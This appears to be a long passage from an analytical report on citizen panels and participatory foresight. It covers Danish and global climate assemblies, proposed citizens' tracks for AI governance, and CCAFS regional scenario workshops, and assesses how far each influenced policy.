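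The panel also lacked a patron in Washington. Its closest connection was an aide to Ed Markey, a local congressman who no longer chaired the telecommunications subcommittee because his party had lost its majority. The organisers tried and failed to involve Vice President Al Gore. Three congressional aides received the report, and none passed it on outside their own offices.

Seven to nine months is a short time to look for effects on policy, but a longer wait would probably have made little difference here, since hardly anyone beyond its first readers had seen the report. All 14 panel members said they would very likely take part again, but several said the chance to influence policy mattered to them. Guston thought that once organisers had shown the method worked, holding more panels without planning for them to influence policy would be a "cruel hoax" on the participants.

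### Denmark, France and the United States

Guston's panel dealt with telecommunications, unlike most European panels, so its subject might partly explain its failure. Dryzek and Tucker (2008), in *Deliberative innovation to different effect*, avoided this problem by comparing conferences on the same subject, GM food, in Denmark, France and the United States. They looked at who set up each conference, how legitimate people thought it was, and how it affected policy and public debate.

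They explain the differences by how each state treats outside groups. Denmark is "actively inclusive": the state brings groups into policymaking and uses panels to integrate their views. France is "exclusive" and uses panels to manage an issue. The United States is "passively inclusive". Anybody may organise and lobby, but the state does little to help, so panels are used for advocacy. The Boston panel fits this description because one of its organisers, the Loka Institute, campaigns for public participation in decisions about technology.

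These studies point to four conditions for uptake: an organiser with ties to parliament, good timing, press coverage and a tradition of public consultation. None of the first three is enough by itself. A parliamentary office ran the 1998 French conference, but the government had already authorised the GM maize. The 1994 British conference had a full-time press officer and led to 128 press reports and 25 radio broadcasts, far more than the Boston panel, but no comparable record of laws followed it.

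The effect of press attention can also fade quickly. A deliberative poll on whether Australia should become a republic appeared live on national television shortly before the 1999 referendum. Support for a republic rose in opinion polls early the next week, but the effect had worn off by the time people voted.

Denmark had all four conditions at once, so nobody can tell from its record how much each contributed. It may also have had a fifth, which is that its politicians already partly agreed with the panels. *Promethean elites encounter precautionary publics*, a study of GM panels in six other countries, describes governing elites as "Promethean", meaning confident in humanity's ability to master nature through technology, and lay panels as more cautious. The study questions whether panels could give policy any real legitimacy where that gap was wide. It contrasts these countries with Denmark,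 whose politicians were more inclined to believe that environmental protection and economic growth could go together. If so, some of the Danish panels' apparent influence came from this existing agreement.

Danish politicians were also selective about which public concerns they took up. *Listened to, but not heard!* compares public concerns about GM food with parliamentary debates in 2002 and 2015, and finds that members did not take up the most basic concerns, especially the feeling that such food is unnatural. A regulator can respond more easily to a worry about labels or safety tests than to an objection to the whole technology.

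### The Danish Board of Technology loses its grant

The Danish board's close ties to parliament did not protect it. Under its founding act of 1995, the board's governors chose its topics, and no member of parliament could be a governor. The act also required the board to favour methods that directly involved the public. But parliament set the board's grant every year in the national budget.

On 15 November 2011 all the parties in Denmark's parliament agreed to add 300 million kroner to a reserve for research. The research ministry explained in its draft repeal bill, *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2011), that part of the money would come from ending the Danish Board of Technology's grant, which was 10.5 million kroner that year. The board's director, Lars Klüver, and its two chairs called the decision shocking. In a letter written the next day, *Nedlæggelse af Teknologirådet*,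 Klüver (2011) pointed out that the board had started EU contracts worth more than 13 million kroner in 2011, more than it received from the state. The heads of similar offices elsewhere in Europe also protested to parliament, in an open letter from their network, EPTA (2011).

Parliament repealed the act in 2012. The recorded reasons concern money and political habits, not any panel's conclusions. In *Skriftlig fremsættelse*, the minister, Østergaard (2012), said that the bill carried out the budget deal and reflected a wish to open up the field in which the board had worked. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, in a 2013 entry sympathetic to the board, attributes the repeal to a sharper split between left and right, which over ten years had reduced dialogue across parliament and so the demand for independent assessments. Requests for parliamentary hearings had fallen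 markedly.

Few members of the public came to the board's defence. Horst (2014), in *On the weakness of strong ties*, suggests that this may have been an unintended result of the board's success in becoming an established institution. In 1995 the US Congress had closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had inspired the European ones. Guston reports that Richard Sclove of the Loka Institute thought the office's failure to involve the public might have left it without supporters to resist the budget cuts. The Danish board had involved the public for a quarter of a century and fared no better. Its panels had only a few hundred members, and a body that works mainly for politicians gives other people little reason to notice its absence.

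The board continued as a private foundation funded by commissions from public agencies, EU institutions and others, with rules meant to keep clients from influencing the results. It merged with another participation organisation in 2023 and, according to EPTA, became Democracy X in 2024. Having many clients protects it from a single budget vote, but it can now run a panel only on a subject that somebody will pay for. A ten-year grant would avoid both problems, though a parliament could still cancel it.

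### Why uptake is hard to establish

Researchers don't always agree on what a panel asked for. According to newDemocracy, the Australian panel of 1999 wanted a pause in new commercial releases of GM food, but Goodin and Dryzek write that it recommended caution, not a ban or a moratorium. If newDemocracy is right, a new release the following year would mean the government had ignored the panel, but not necessarily if Goodin and Dryzek are.

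Even a clear recommendation may match a decision that officials had already taken, as most of the French panel's did in 1998. The British government promised mandatory labelling after "GM Nation?", but the EU had adopted new labelling rules in September 2003, and these bound Britain whatever its public had said. Suppose a panel makes ten recommendations and the government carries out five, four of which it would have carried out anyway. The panel is responsible for one, though its organisers could truthfully report that the government had adopted half. This problem is worst for consensus reports, which tend to contain proposals that few people oppose.

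Effects may also take years to appear, and by then other factors have influenced policy too. Michels and Binnema (2015) note that a citizens' forum is often only one of many actors. They judge that the evidence on policy impact is scarce and suggests the impact is low.

Assessments of a panel's influence may depend on who makes them. Eight electricity companies in Texas commissioned deliberative polls between 1996 and 1998, in which customers became much keener on energy conservation and showed that they would pay more for renewable power. The companies added renewable energy to their plans, and a 1999 state law required retailers to get about 3 per cent of their electricity from renewable sources by 2009. James Fishkin, who invented the method and organised the polls, credits them with the largest investments in renewable energy in the state's history. Other commentators called it "disingenuous"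 to credit the polls alone, since advocates had long argued for these policies, but the polls did give those advocates evidence that customers agreed.

Even later studies often have a link to organisers. Russell (2017), in *The macro-impacts of citizen deliberation processes*, notes that researchers seldom study political impact empirically. The newDemocracy Foundation, which promotes such processes, paid for the research. This doesn't make the work wrong, but the foundation has more reason to commission a study of a jury that a minister praised than of one that people forgot. Guston, unusually, chose a panel because it was the country's first, before anyone knew whether it had worked. The organisers had run out of money for an evaluation, so he had his graduate class do one.

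### What stronger evidence would look like

The Leicester case comes closest, because the health authority had published its plan before the jury met. The petition can explain why the authority spared Glenfield, but it explains less well why the authority chose the General for planned care, as the jury had recommended.

Researchers could apply the same reasoning to documents by comparing drafts of a law or strategy from before and after a panel's report and looking for wording, figures or proposals that appear only in the later drafts. They would then check whether the same material had already appeared in a foreign law or come from a lobby group or expert committee. Blok did something similar for the writing of a panel's report, when he found a sociologist's phrases in the Danish panel's report of 2003.

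Distinctive wording is valuable because officials are unlikely to produce it by chance. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{match if the panel had influence})}{P(\text{match if it had none})}.$$

In an invented example, a researcher starts with a 20 per cent belief that a panel influenced a law. A call for "better labelling" might appear in the law 90 per cent of the time if the panel had influence and 60 per cent of the time if it had none, so finding it raises the belief only to about 27 per cent. Finding an unusual proposal that would appear 90 per cent of the time with influence and 5 per cent without it raises the belief to about 82 per cent. Ten matches on popular proposals can therefore be less convincing than one match on an unusual proposal, particularly when the popular proposals tend to appear together.

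Drafts may not show influence that produces no text, such as a minister's decision not to legislate. To detect it, researchers would need officials to write down their intentions before the panel meets and keep the record sealed until afterwards, so that it doesn't become a bargaining position. Outsiders should then follow up after one, five and ten years.

An organiser with more good topics than money could choose among them at random. If the Danish board had picked its six topics for 2002 this way from a shortlist, researchers could have compared later laws on the chosen topics with those on the rest. At six topics a year, though, they would have needed a decade or more to detect anything but a large effect, and the board's grant lasted only ten more years.

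## Citizen deliberation across many countries

When the Danish Board of Technology ran a panel in Denmark, it could give the report to the parliament that paid for it. In 2009 the board used its methods internationally, in a project that asked about 4,000 people in 38 countries what they wanted from that year's UN climate summit, but there was no world parliament to receive the results. Later projects have tried to solve this problem in different ways, and some campaigners now want a similar process for AI.

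### What changes at a global scale

Nobody is in charge of global governance, as Mellier and Wilson (2023) point out in *A Global Citizens’ Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*. In a single country, a president or parliament usually sets the question for a citizens' assembly and decides how to respond. At the UN, governments negotiate through delegates who follow instructions from home, and the secretariat that runs the talks cannot make decisions. There is also no global election in which voters could punish anyone who ignores an assembly. Organisers therefore have to persuade many governments separately or find a UN body that will pass on the assembly's message.

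Organizers have to raise money from several sources, work in dozens of languages and reach people who have no computer or reliable electricity. One solution is to hold a separate meeting in each country, in local languages, and combine the results. This is fairly cheap and reaches thousands of people, but participants in Malawi never hear from those in Norway. Another is to bring a single group together online, with interpreters. Its members can argue with each other, but most countries will have no one in the group.

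### World Wide Views

The Danish board chose separate meetings for its project, World Wide Views on Global Warming. On 26 September 2009 it held 44 meetings, with about 100 people at each. Universities and non-governmental organisations ran them and mostly found their own funding.

All participants received the same booklet and saw the same videos, based mainly on the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. A board of scientists reviewed the material, and focus groups in several parts of the world tested early drafts. Riedy and Herriman (2011), who helped to run the Australian meeting, report in *Deliberative Mini-publics and the Global Deliberative System* that local organisers translated the material but could not add anything, even about their own country.

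People discussed the issues at small tables and then voted on 12 questions with preset answers. In the last session, each table wrote a recommendation in its own words. The Swiss Academy of Sciences' *Results of the World Wide Views on Global Warming* reports that 91 per cent thought a deal at the summit was urgent. About 89 per cent wanted industrialised countries to cut their emissions in the short term by at least 25 to 40 per cent. World Wide Views' *Policy Report* called the results "remarkably consistent" across regions and income groups.

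Two more rounds followed, which Chhetri, Ghimire and colleagues (2020) describe in *Global citizen deliberation*:

| Subject and date | Participants | Countries | Link to UN talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming, September 2009 | About 4,000 | 38 | No official link |
| Biodiversity, September 2012 | More than 3,000 | 25 | Two side events at the UN biodiversity conference in India |
| Climate and energy, June 2015 | Nearly 10,000 | 76 | The UN climate secretariat was a co-organiser |

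*World Wide Views*, an encyclopedia entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, reports that most participants in 2012 were very worried about biodiversity loss and supported legal measures to expand protected areas at sea. The 2015 round had 29 questions, and it began in Fiji and ended 27 hours later in Arizona. The Danish Board of Technology's *WWViews* explains that the questions reflected disputes in the UN negotiations. This made the answers more useful to negotiators, but it also meant that 10,000 people discussed topics chosen because negotiators disagreed about them.

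### Who took part, and how much each person counted

Each country recruited its own participants. In Australia, a market research company drew 5,000 random telephone numbers and found 250 interested people, of whom 105 took part. Even so, 41 per cent of the participants had completed tertiary education, against a quota of 24 per cent, and only 19 per cent were aged 18 to 34, against a quota of 36 per cent. In 2015, project managers chose participants from among people who had applied.

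Goldschmidt and Scheel (2016) surveyed participants at 18 of the 97 sites for *World Wide Views Initiative*, their evaluation of the 2015 round. The worldwide sample looked well balanced by sex and age because imbalances at different sites had partly cancelled out. Some sites had no older people, and at one site 65 per cent were men.

Chhetri and colleagues reply, as defenders of consensus conferences do, that the aim is a mixed group, not a statistical sample. That is a fair defence of a report full of arguments, but World Wide Views mainly produces percentages, and readers will take "91 per cent" as a measure of world opinion.

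The worldwide totals also gave people in small countries far more weight than people in large ones. In 2009 China, with more than 1.3 billion people, and Saint Lucia, with about 170,000, each held one meeting of about the same size, so a Saint Lucian counted roughly 7,600 times as much as a Chinese person. Weighting by population would correct this, but the world result would then depend heavily on about 100 people in one Chinese meeting. The UN General Assembly has the same problem, since each state has one vote whatever its size.

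### What the standard questions left out

Using identical material in every country saves money, stops local organisers from slanting the briefing, and lets the project tell negotiators that people in rich and poor countries want the same thing. Riedy and Herriman think the drawbacks outweighed these benefits, because participants could not reframe the issue or learn what a global target would mean for their own country. For example, 31 per cent of the Australians voted for emission cuts of more than 40 per cent by 2020 after 45 minutes of discussion. Such cuts would have raised energy prices a great deal, but participants had almost no information on the effect on household bills.

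Riedy and Herriman also doubt that the results were comparable, because each country translated the material and chose participants in its own way. They add that the design suited Denmark but not countries where a panel has to compete with lobbyists for attention.

Other critics, whom Chhetri and colleagues cite, say that the project treated people as passive recipients of the IPCC's view. But the booklet did not simply dictate the answers, since people voted differently in different countries. Chhetri and colleagues compared 25 countries in the 2015 round and found significant differences between them on all five subjects they tested. Most participants wanted a legally binding global goal of zero emissions. Support was especially strong in Italy and Britain, while Americans were more likely than others to reject the goal. In Cameroon and Myanmar, an unusually large share wanted it to bind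 only developed and emerging economies.

The material did not erase national differences in opinion, although some of these differences may come from how sites recruited participants. A site with no older people can differ from its neighbour because of age rather than country, and statistical tests that assume random samples cannot separate the two effects.

The limits on what people could say are harder to defend. A multiple-choice question shows which listed options people prefer, but it cannot reveal a danger that its author overlooked. The written recommendations partly made up for this in 2009. In 2015 a sizeable share of those surveyed told Goldschmidt and Scheel that the final results had left out essential points from their discussions.

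The same evaluation found that people left much more confident in their opinions, although they also reported that the discussions had not included enough scientific information. At all 18 sites surveyed, participants became more inclined to see their own country as the world leader in fighting climate change, though they could not all be right. Goldschmidt and Scheel suggest adding written recommendations from each site to the votes. Organisers could go further by keeping a few common questions and giving each country part of the day for its own. This would make the results less comparable across countries, but they were already less comparable than the percentages suggest.

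### Reaching the negotiators

Riedy and Herriman found no evidence that the 2009 round influenced any country's position at the summit. The round took place only two months before the summit, when governments had largely settled their positions. In Australia, the climate minister endorsed the event beforehand, but no politician would accept the results and explain how they would respond to them. The organisers did meet public servants, including a member of the negotiating team. In 2010 the prime minister, Julia Gillard, promised a citizens' assembly on climate change, but she dropped the idea after public criticism. Riedy and Herriman think their work may have made such an assembly easier to imagine.

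The results of the 2015 round came out six months before the Paris summit and were presented at the negotiations in Bonn. The round had the support of the French government. World Wide Views quotes Nick Nuttall, then spokesperson for the UN climate secretariat, calling the results useful. But the secretariat had helped to organise the event, and in the quoted remark Nuttall doesn't name a decision or a line of the Paris Agreement that changed because of them. Closer ties gave the participants a better hearing, but they don't show that the results were used.

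### The Global Assembly of 2021

The Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis brought one group together online from October to December 2021. Civil society organisations set it up around the climate summit in Glasgow, and its members discussed how humanity could address the crisis "in a fair and effective way".

The organisers selected members in two stages. An algorithm picked 100 points on the map, weighted by population, and near each point the organisers found a community host, usually a local organisation, to recruit several candidates. A second lottery then drew one member per point from the pool of 675 candidates, so that the group would match the world's population in sex, age, education and opinions about climate change. It came close on all of these. About 70 per cent of the members lived on ten dollars a day or less, according to UNA-UK, a British charity that supports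 the UN.

The group was less representative by country. Each of its 100 seats represented almost 80 million people. China and India had 18 seats each, and only 49 countries or territories had any. Haiti, the Bahamas and the Pacific islands, all highly exposed to climate change, had none.

The hosts let people who would never appear in an online survey take part. They provided a computer and an internet connection, translated the material and interpreted during the sessions. One host brought a member a new shirt to wear on camera. The Global Assembly's *Terms of Reference for Community Hosts* offered each host $3,500, of which $700 went to the member. The Global Assembly's *Facilitation Guide of the 2021 Core Assembly* records that 98 people took part in 20 sessions totalling 68 hours, whereas most participants in World Wide Views took part for a single day.

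Anyone could also run a community assembly with the same materials. Mellier and Wilson, who helped organise the whole project, report that more than 400 organisations registered and 1,300 people took part. There was no good way to collect and compare what these groups concluded.

### What the evaluators found

Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, studied the assembly through surveys, recordings and 48 interviews. Their research centre at the University of Canberra was a founding partner, Curato had chaired an advisory committee, and one of the team had taken notes for a discussion group. But none of them was directly involved in designing the project or making its decisions, and they describe its faults frankly. The report concentrates on members from disadvantaged backgrounds, so it covers less of how well-connected and more educated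 members experienced the assembly.

The lottery was less random in recruiting people than in choosing places. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between host and member, but some hosts recruited friends, colleagues or people they knew through language classes. Covid-19 restrictions ruled out knocking on doors in many places. A host in a Latin American city said that approaching strangers in the street might work in Europe but was too dangerous locally. People with ties to local organisations therefore had a better chance of being selected. Riedy and Herriman had found a similar problem in Australia, where recruiting by random telephone calls still produced too many graduates.

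The members' views varied less than their backgrounds. About a third had said when they were recruited that climate change was not a global crisis, yet nobody argued in the group discussions that it wasn't real. This is not very surprising, since people can accept that climate change is real without considering it a global crisis. It is more surprising that members said little about adapting to a hotter climate, a major concern in poorer countries. Hardly anyone questioned economic growth either.

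Curato and colleagues suggest that the expert evidence is part of the reason. The committee that selected it favoured action possible within five years. Members often compared the assembly to a classroom, with facilitators as teachers, and most expert testimony came as recorded videos, which they could not question. Members of the French GM food panel had been able to interrupt their lecturers. In the assembly, people who had left school early and were meeting scientists for the first time, through a screen, behaved like pupils, so experts dominated without anyone having to intend it.

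The quality of interpreting varied, and English was the common language for notes and translation. Some members had power cuts, or lived where going out to an evening session was risky. Offering more languages and setting stricter criteria for choosing translators could reduce the language problem, but better design could not make evening travel safe or give members more free time.

### The official response

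UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the British president of the summit endorsed the assembly. But Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues (2025) found in *Analysing the Global Assembly's influence* that neither the summit nor any government formally endorsed the assembly's recommendations. Members presented their declaration on the summit's first day, when much of the negotiating had already happened, and approved the final version in December, after the summit had ended.

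The organisers kept the assembly independent on principle, but this was one reason its declaration was easy for negotiators to ignore. They did not seek a mandate from the UN climate body because they feared that powerful institutions would take the assembly over. While members were drafting the declaration, the team discussed whether to prompt them to consider coal and other fossil fuels, which were likely to be prominent in Glasgow, but decided that this would be too much interference.

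World Wide Views made the opposite choice in 2015, when it took its questions from the negotiations. Officials pay more attention to the results when they set the agenda, but the assembly then answers their questions rather than its own. If organisers refuse to let officials set it, they may produce results that no institution has agreed to consider. Conway-Lamb and colleagues recommend a middle course, in which an assembly takes up items already on official agendas, times its work to fit the decisions and keeps the freedom to suggest alternatives. They also want it to deal with several institutions, because climate cooperation now extends well beyond the UN climate talks.

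About 70 per cent of the members who answered the first survey expected the assembly to make a considerable difference or more. After the summit, little more than half did. The organisers admitted that they had raised expectations too high. Mellier and Wilson emphasise that the share of members who felt they personally had a great deal of influence over the climate crisis rose by 17.6 percentage points. Feeling influential is good for the members, but the feeling may not last if no institution gives them actual influence.

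### The 2026 assembly on food and climate

*Where next for global climate deliberation* treats the 2021 assembly as a proof of concept and argues for an expanded, perhaps permanent, role in climate governance. Before any such role was established, a second assembly, the Global Citizens' Assembly, asked what people should change about how they grow, share and eat food, so that everyone has enough while the world tackles climate change. *Climate and food from a global perspective*, published by Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for direct democracy, describes how it worked.

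The organisers again drew the places by lottery, in September 2025, but gave slightly more weight to regions threatened by climate change. This is a sensible response to the absence of Haiti and the Pacific islands in 2021, though it makes the group a little less representative of the world. The 105 members met online in 14 three-hour sessions from 17 January to 14 March 2026, in working groups based on time zones. This gave them 42 hours, about three-fifths of the time their predecessors had.

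The members agreed by consensus on 22 calls to action. The related publications group the themes under farming, cities, identity and health. Proposals include putting farming communities at the centre of the transition and recognising food as part of a people's culture. As with the consensus conferences, few governments would say they opposed these calls, so any influence will be hard to detect.

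A coalition that included governments organised the assembly, so it had closer official ties than its predecessor. It presented the results during London Climate Action Week in June 2026 to journalists, scientists, policymakers and climate leaders, who had no duty to reply. Less than six months later, it is too early to judge uptake.

### Global dialogues and assemblies on AI

Organisers have begun to apply the same methods to AI. Missions Publiques, a French organisation that helped to run World Wide Views in 2015, used a similar format for "We, the Internet", in which several thousand people in dozens of countries discussed the future of the internet, including AI, in 2020. The Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit, runs Global Dialogues, which repeatedly asks about a thousand people around the world for their views on AI. It is separate from the UN's Global Dialogue on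 AI Governance. Unlike a single assembly, repeated rounds can show how opinion changes as the technology develops. But like the other online studies of AI, Global Dialogues misses people who can't afford an internet connection.

In 2024 Connected by Data, a British organisation that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, set out five options for global citizen deliberation on AI. The climate projects give some idea of how each might turn out:

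| Option | Closest precedent | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens review AI summits and scientific reports | World Wide Views 2015 | Officials and scientists have already chosen the subjects |
| An independent global assembly on AI | Global Assembly 2021 | No government has promised to answer |
| Separate dialogues around the world | World Wide Views 2009 | Organisers struggle to combine or compare the results |
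| An online process that uses software to gather and sort opinions | Global Dialogues | People without good internet access are missing |
| AI as a subject within other deliberations | Existing national and local assemblies | AI competes with other subjects for time |

The review of summits and reports looks the most promising for uptake, because it gives citizens a text to comment on and a date by which comments are useful. But it is also the option in which citizens are least likely to name a risk that the experts missed. Organisers could reduce that problem by asking members what worries them before they see any report.

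### Close to where AI is used

Stefaan Verhulst, a co-founder of the Governance Lab at New York University, and Claudia Chwalisz, who founded the organisation DemocracyNext, have responded to such proposals by arguing that participation belongs close to where AI is deployed. Local participation has clear advantages. A hospital that wants to use AI for triage, or a town that must decide whether to allow a data centre, has a specific decision to make and the power to make it. The people affected can see the results and complain to someone they can reach. Most of the Global Assembly's difficulties, from translation to the lack of anyone to respond to it, would disappear.

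Some decisions about AI are made far from its users. The young people and grandmothers of Ocean View in Cape Town could tell a local school that a learning app needs to speak Afrikaaps, but they could not tell an American company what to charge for it or how much testing to do before releasing a more capable model. Harm that crosses borders, such as a cyberattack, also affects people who had no part in the local decision. It makes sense to leave uses of AI to local and national panels and take to a global one only the questions that no town or country can settle alone. Cooperation between countries and control of the most advanced systems, both raised by GO-Science's scenarios, would qualify.

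### A citizens' track at the UN

In March 2026, Connected by Data and the Iswe Foundation, where Mellier and Wilson work, held an online meeting to plan a citizens' track for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They worked with a section of the Swiss foreign ministry, and more than 50 people attended. They modelled the track on one for climate that launched at the 2025 UN summit in Brazil and runs alongside the climate negotiations every year. An annual cycle suits the UN better than a single event, because a panel that misses one decision can try to influence the next.

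The organisers planned to send early ideas to the UN's consultation by the end of April and to finish a position paper by July, when the Global Dialogue would meet in Geneva. They also wanted to collect examples of public participation and show them at AI for Good, a UN-backed summit taking place at the same time. This would put the case for citizen participation in front of the delegates but would not give citizens a formal part in the Dialogue.

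Some attendees disliked the word "citizen", which can exclude immigrants and refugees. Others worried that the UN's usual practice of including governments, companies and organisations mostly gives influence to those with money and specialist knowledge. Attendees also called strongly for involving communities in the Global South, particularly where companies are building data centres. Jovan Kurbalija, an expert on digital diplomacy, stressed subsidiarity, the principle that the most local body able to handle a matter should decide it. His view is close to Verhulst and Chwalisz's. Some also distrusted the UN itself, citing reports that AI for Good had censored critical speeches.

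The track was still a proposal without a guaranteed audience when its supporters set out these plans. Its best opportunity may be the next AI summit, in Geneva in 2027. A Swiss ministry already supports the work, and Switzerland, as host, could promise before any citizens meet to put their conclusions on the summit's agenda and publish a reply.

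## Regional foresight programmes and who took part in them

A regional programme should have an easier time than a global assembly because its organisers can meet people in person, work in fewer languages and often know which ministry might use the result. Some regional programmes cover part of one country, such as a province or a river basin, while others cover a group of countries, such as East Africa. A provincial government can act on a conclusion through its own budget. A group of countries usually has only a secretariat and a council of ministers, so its members have to agree before much can be done.

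The kind of region also affects what counts as an uncertainty. Vervoort, Thornton and colleagues (2014), in *Challenges to scenario-guided adaptive action on food security under climate change*, use the term "decision space" for what an actor can control. A government can choose national farm policy, but a village can only prepare for it, because the policy lies outside the village's decision space. Scenarios that help one may therefore be useless to the other.

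### Regions inside European countries

In Europe, regional foresight has mostly meant foresight for part of a country. FOREN, a network partly funded by the EU, wanted to make foresight a normal part of regional development planning and published a practical guide in 2001. *Why Regional Foresight* (2002) lists five essential elements in FOREN's definition of foresight. One is debate and analysis with "a wide variety of stakeholders", whereas experts tended to keep older futures studies to themselves. A study for the Committee of the Regions, the EU's assembly of local and regional representatives, cites a European Commission definition that also includes the word "participatory".

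A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in the outcome, but organisers who look for stakeholders usually find organisations, such as a university, a chamber of commerce or a trade union. A regional exercise can therefore meet both definitions without including a single resident who isn't there for work. FOREN's own members were also organisations. Region Stuttgart's *FOREN* lists two kinds, institutions that worked on foresight and institutions that worked on regional development. They were well placed to write a manual but less likely to notice which groups were missing.

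Foresight still became common. The Commission-funded European Foresight Monitoring Network mapped more than 2,000 initiatives in Europe and elsewhere between 2004 and 2008 (European Commission, *Mapping Foresight*). *How are foresight methods selected* (Popper, 2008) uses the network's records to study why organisers choose one method over another. Such a catalogue is good evidence of how much foresight took place, but not of how much the results were used.

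### How East Africans chose their uncertainties

The best-documented regional foresight programme covers food and climate. The CGIAR, a global partnership for agricultural research, ran it through its programme on Climate Change, Agriculture and Food Security (CCAFS). It started in East Africa with people from Ethiopia, Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania, Rwanda and Burundi who worked for governments, regional research organisations and civil society.

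Over two workshops, the participants agreed on the subject and on 2030 as the end date. They then chose two critical uncertainties. One was whether the countries would integrate economically and politically or remain fragmented. The other was whether governments and other organisations would act early on hunger, rural poverty and environmental damage, or only react to them.

| | Act early | React |
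|---|---|---|
| **Countries integrate** | Industrious Ants: food supplies and livelihoods improve, but corruption persists | Herd of Zebra: industry grows, and leaders neglect food and the environment until a crisis comes |
| **Countries stay fragmented** | Lone Leopards: some countries succeed quickly, amid mistrust and instability | Sleeping Lions: leaders ignore or profit from the exploitation of land, and unrest changes nothing |

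A climate programme had brought these people together, but they chose two political questions. They kept climate change and population growth the same in all four futures because they expected these to differ little by 2030. This is the clearest case so far of regional participants determining what a set of scenarios is about, though no group of outside experts did the same exercise for comparison.

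The second axis, whether governments act early, shares a weakness with the OECD's 2024 grid for some users. The policy advisers who later worked with the scenarios partly control it, while for a farmers' association it is an outside condition. The organisers reduced this problem by asking participants to look for difficulties in the best future and opportunities in the worst. In Industrious Ants, the best future, the region struggles to design policies that would make its food production independent. In Sleeping Lions, the worst, civil society becomes active again.

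Some users found two axes too narrow, so later regions used between four and six factors. Veeger, Mason-D'Croz and colleagues (2019), in *Crash-testing policies*, explain how this worked in Central America. The participants chose markets, the capacity of the state, water and the distribution of wealth, and gave them four, three, two and four possible states. That makes

$$4\times3\times2\times4=96$$

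possible futures. The participants struck out combinations they thought impossible, such as regulated markets under a weak state. A computer program then selected six that differed widely, and the participants chose four of them to write up. Experts made the same kind of cut for Britain's first AI scenarios. In both cases the people who decide what is impossible have a lot of power, but in Central America they came from the region that the scenarios described.

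### What the global models left out

The organisers then quantified the stories with two computer models of world agricultural markets, IMPACT and GLOBIOM. In East Africa they held a third workshop for this, where participants estimated how a list of indicators would change in each scenario and explained their reasoning. When participants later found some of the models' results implausible for the region, the modellers changed the inputs and ran the models again.

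The participants had asked for 24 indicators. The models could use or produce 15 of them, including crop yields, trade and the calories available per person. They couldn't represent the other nine, which included corruption, political stability, poverty, equity and nutrition. Neither model distinguishes between social groups. The organisers kept all 24 indicators and recorded the direction of change for the nine, but a minister's briefing is more likely to include a figure from a model than a note that an indicator would rise or fall.

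In two scenarios for Central America, Mayan Prophecy and Libertarians without Liberty, the food available per person is almost the same once the models include climate change. But more people would probably go hungry in Libertarians without Liberty, where markets increase inequality, than in Mayan Prophecy, where a capable state reduces it. An official who read only the figures would miss this difference.

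To make the regions comparable, the team also compared its inputs with the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, global scenarios that climate researchers use. In each region the participants' stories came first, and the comparison showed where they departed from the global assumptions. If the organisers had started with the global scenarios, the participants could only have filled in local details.

### Who spoke for each region

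Organisers chose participants for their knowledge and influence and did not try to sample the population. For Central America and the Andes, they looked for people from a range of disciplines with "a certain degree of influence in decision-making", and asked organisations in the region to suggest participants.

| Workshop | Government | Business and civil society | Universities and international NGOs | Total |
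|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central America | 9 | 8 | 11 | 28 |
| Andes | 15 | 3 | 9 | 27 |

More than half of the Andean group worked for governments, and three people came from business and civil society combined. By 2014, more than 240 organisations had taken part across five regions, according to CCAFS's *Regional scenarios to guide policies, investments and institutional change* (2014). They included farmers' organisations, but that count does not show how many participants made their living from small farms.

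Representatives can still raise the concerns of the people they work for. After the East African scenarios were complete, the organisers held a workshop in Arusha for 20 policy advisers and regional officials, and another in Nairobi for 22 people from civil society, NGOs and associations of farmers and agricultural businesses. One weakness these groups identified was that the East African Farmers Federation was only an observer in the East African Community, the regional bloc, and they proposed giving it a more active voice. Officials alone might not have raised this, but Vervoort and colleagues combine the two workshops' results, so it isn't clear who did.

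Recruiting through acquaintances can also make a group more uniform than it looks. *Scenarios of Good Anthropocenes in southern Africa* (Hamann, Biggs and colleagues, 2020) describes a workshop in Cape Town for scientists, practitioners and artists, in four groups of five or six. The organisers found them through their professional networks and through people they had already invited. Each group received three "seeds", which are small existing projects or technologies, and imagined a good future in which these had become normal. All four groups imagined decentralised government, a strong emphasis on equity, closer connections between people and more respect for nature. This agreement may partly reflect the workshop's design, because the organisers had asked for positive futures, chosen the seeds for their contribution to sustainability and invited people from overlapping circles. People outside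 those circles might have imagined a good future with a strong state and much more industry.

### Testing national policies

In East Africa the organisers first used the scenarios to develop joint plans among many organisations. People made new contacts and produced proposals, but the plans were additions to what ministries were already doing, so they had little chance of becoming policy. The programme therefore asked participants in six regions to name decisions already under way that could use scenarios instead. They named 81, and the organisers initially took up 23.

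Veeger and colleagues call the method that came out of this a crash test. Participants review a draft policy, adapt the regional scenarios to the country and check whether each measure would work in all four. They rewrite measures that fail in several scenarios. For example, the East African proposal to link early warnings of food shortages to food reserves would work differently across the scenarios. In Industrious Ants, governments would accept a regional reserve but take a long time to build it. In Lone Leopards, each country would need its own reserve, and in Sleeping Lions the money might have to come from outside Africa.

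The five Latin American cases in *Crash-testing policies* had different outcomes:

| Policy | Who wanted the scenario workshop | Contact with policymakers | Did they use the recommendations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honduras: farm adaptation strategy | Agriculture ministry | Months before, brief after | Yes |
| Costa Rica: national climate pledge | Environment ministry | Frequent, before and after | Yes |
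| Central America: climate-smart farming strategy | Council of agriculture ministers | Six months before, and a seat on the committee after | Yes |
| Peru: farm adaptation plan | CCAFS and a UN conservation centre | One month before, little after | No |
| Colombia: farm adaptation plan | CCAFS and a UN conservation centre | One month before, some after | No |

The most specific evidence of uptake comes from Honduras, where the government added an objective on adaptation in the food sector, along with plans for a climate information system and for matching crops and livestock to suitable land. In Peru, the officials in charge were busy organising a UN climate summit and had no money for the plan. In Colombia, the ministry changed leaders and never held the meeting at which participants would have presented their ideas.

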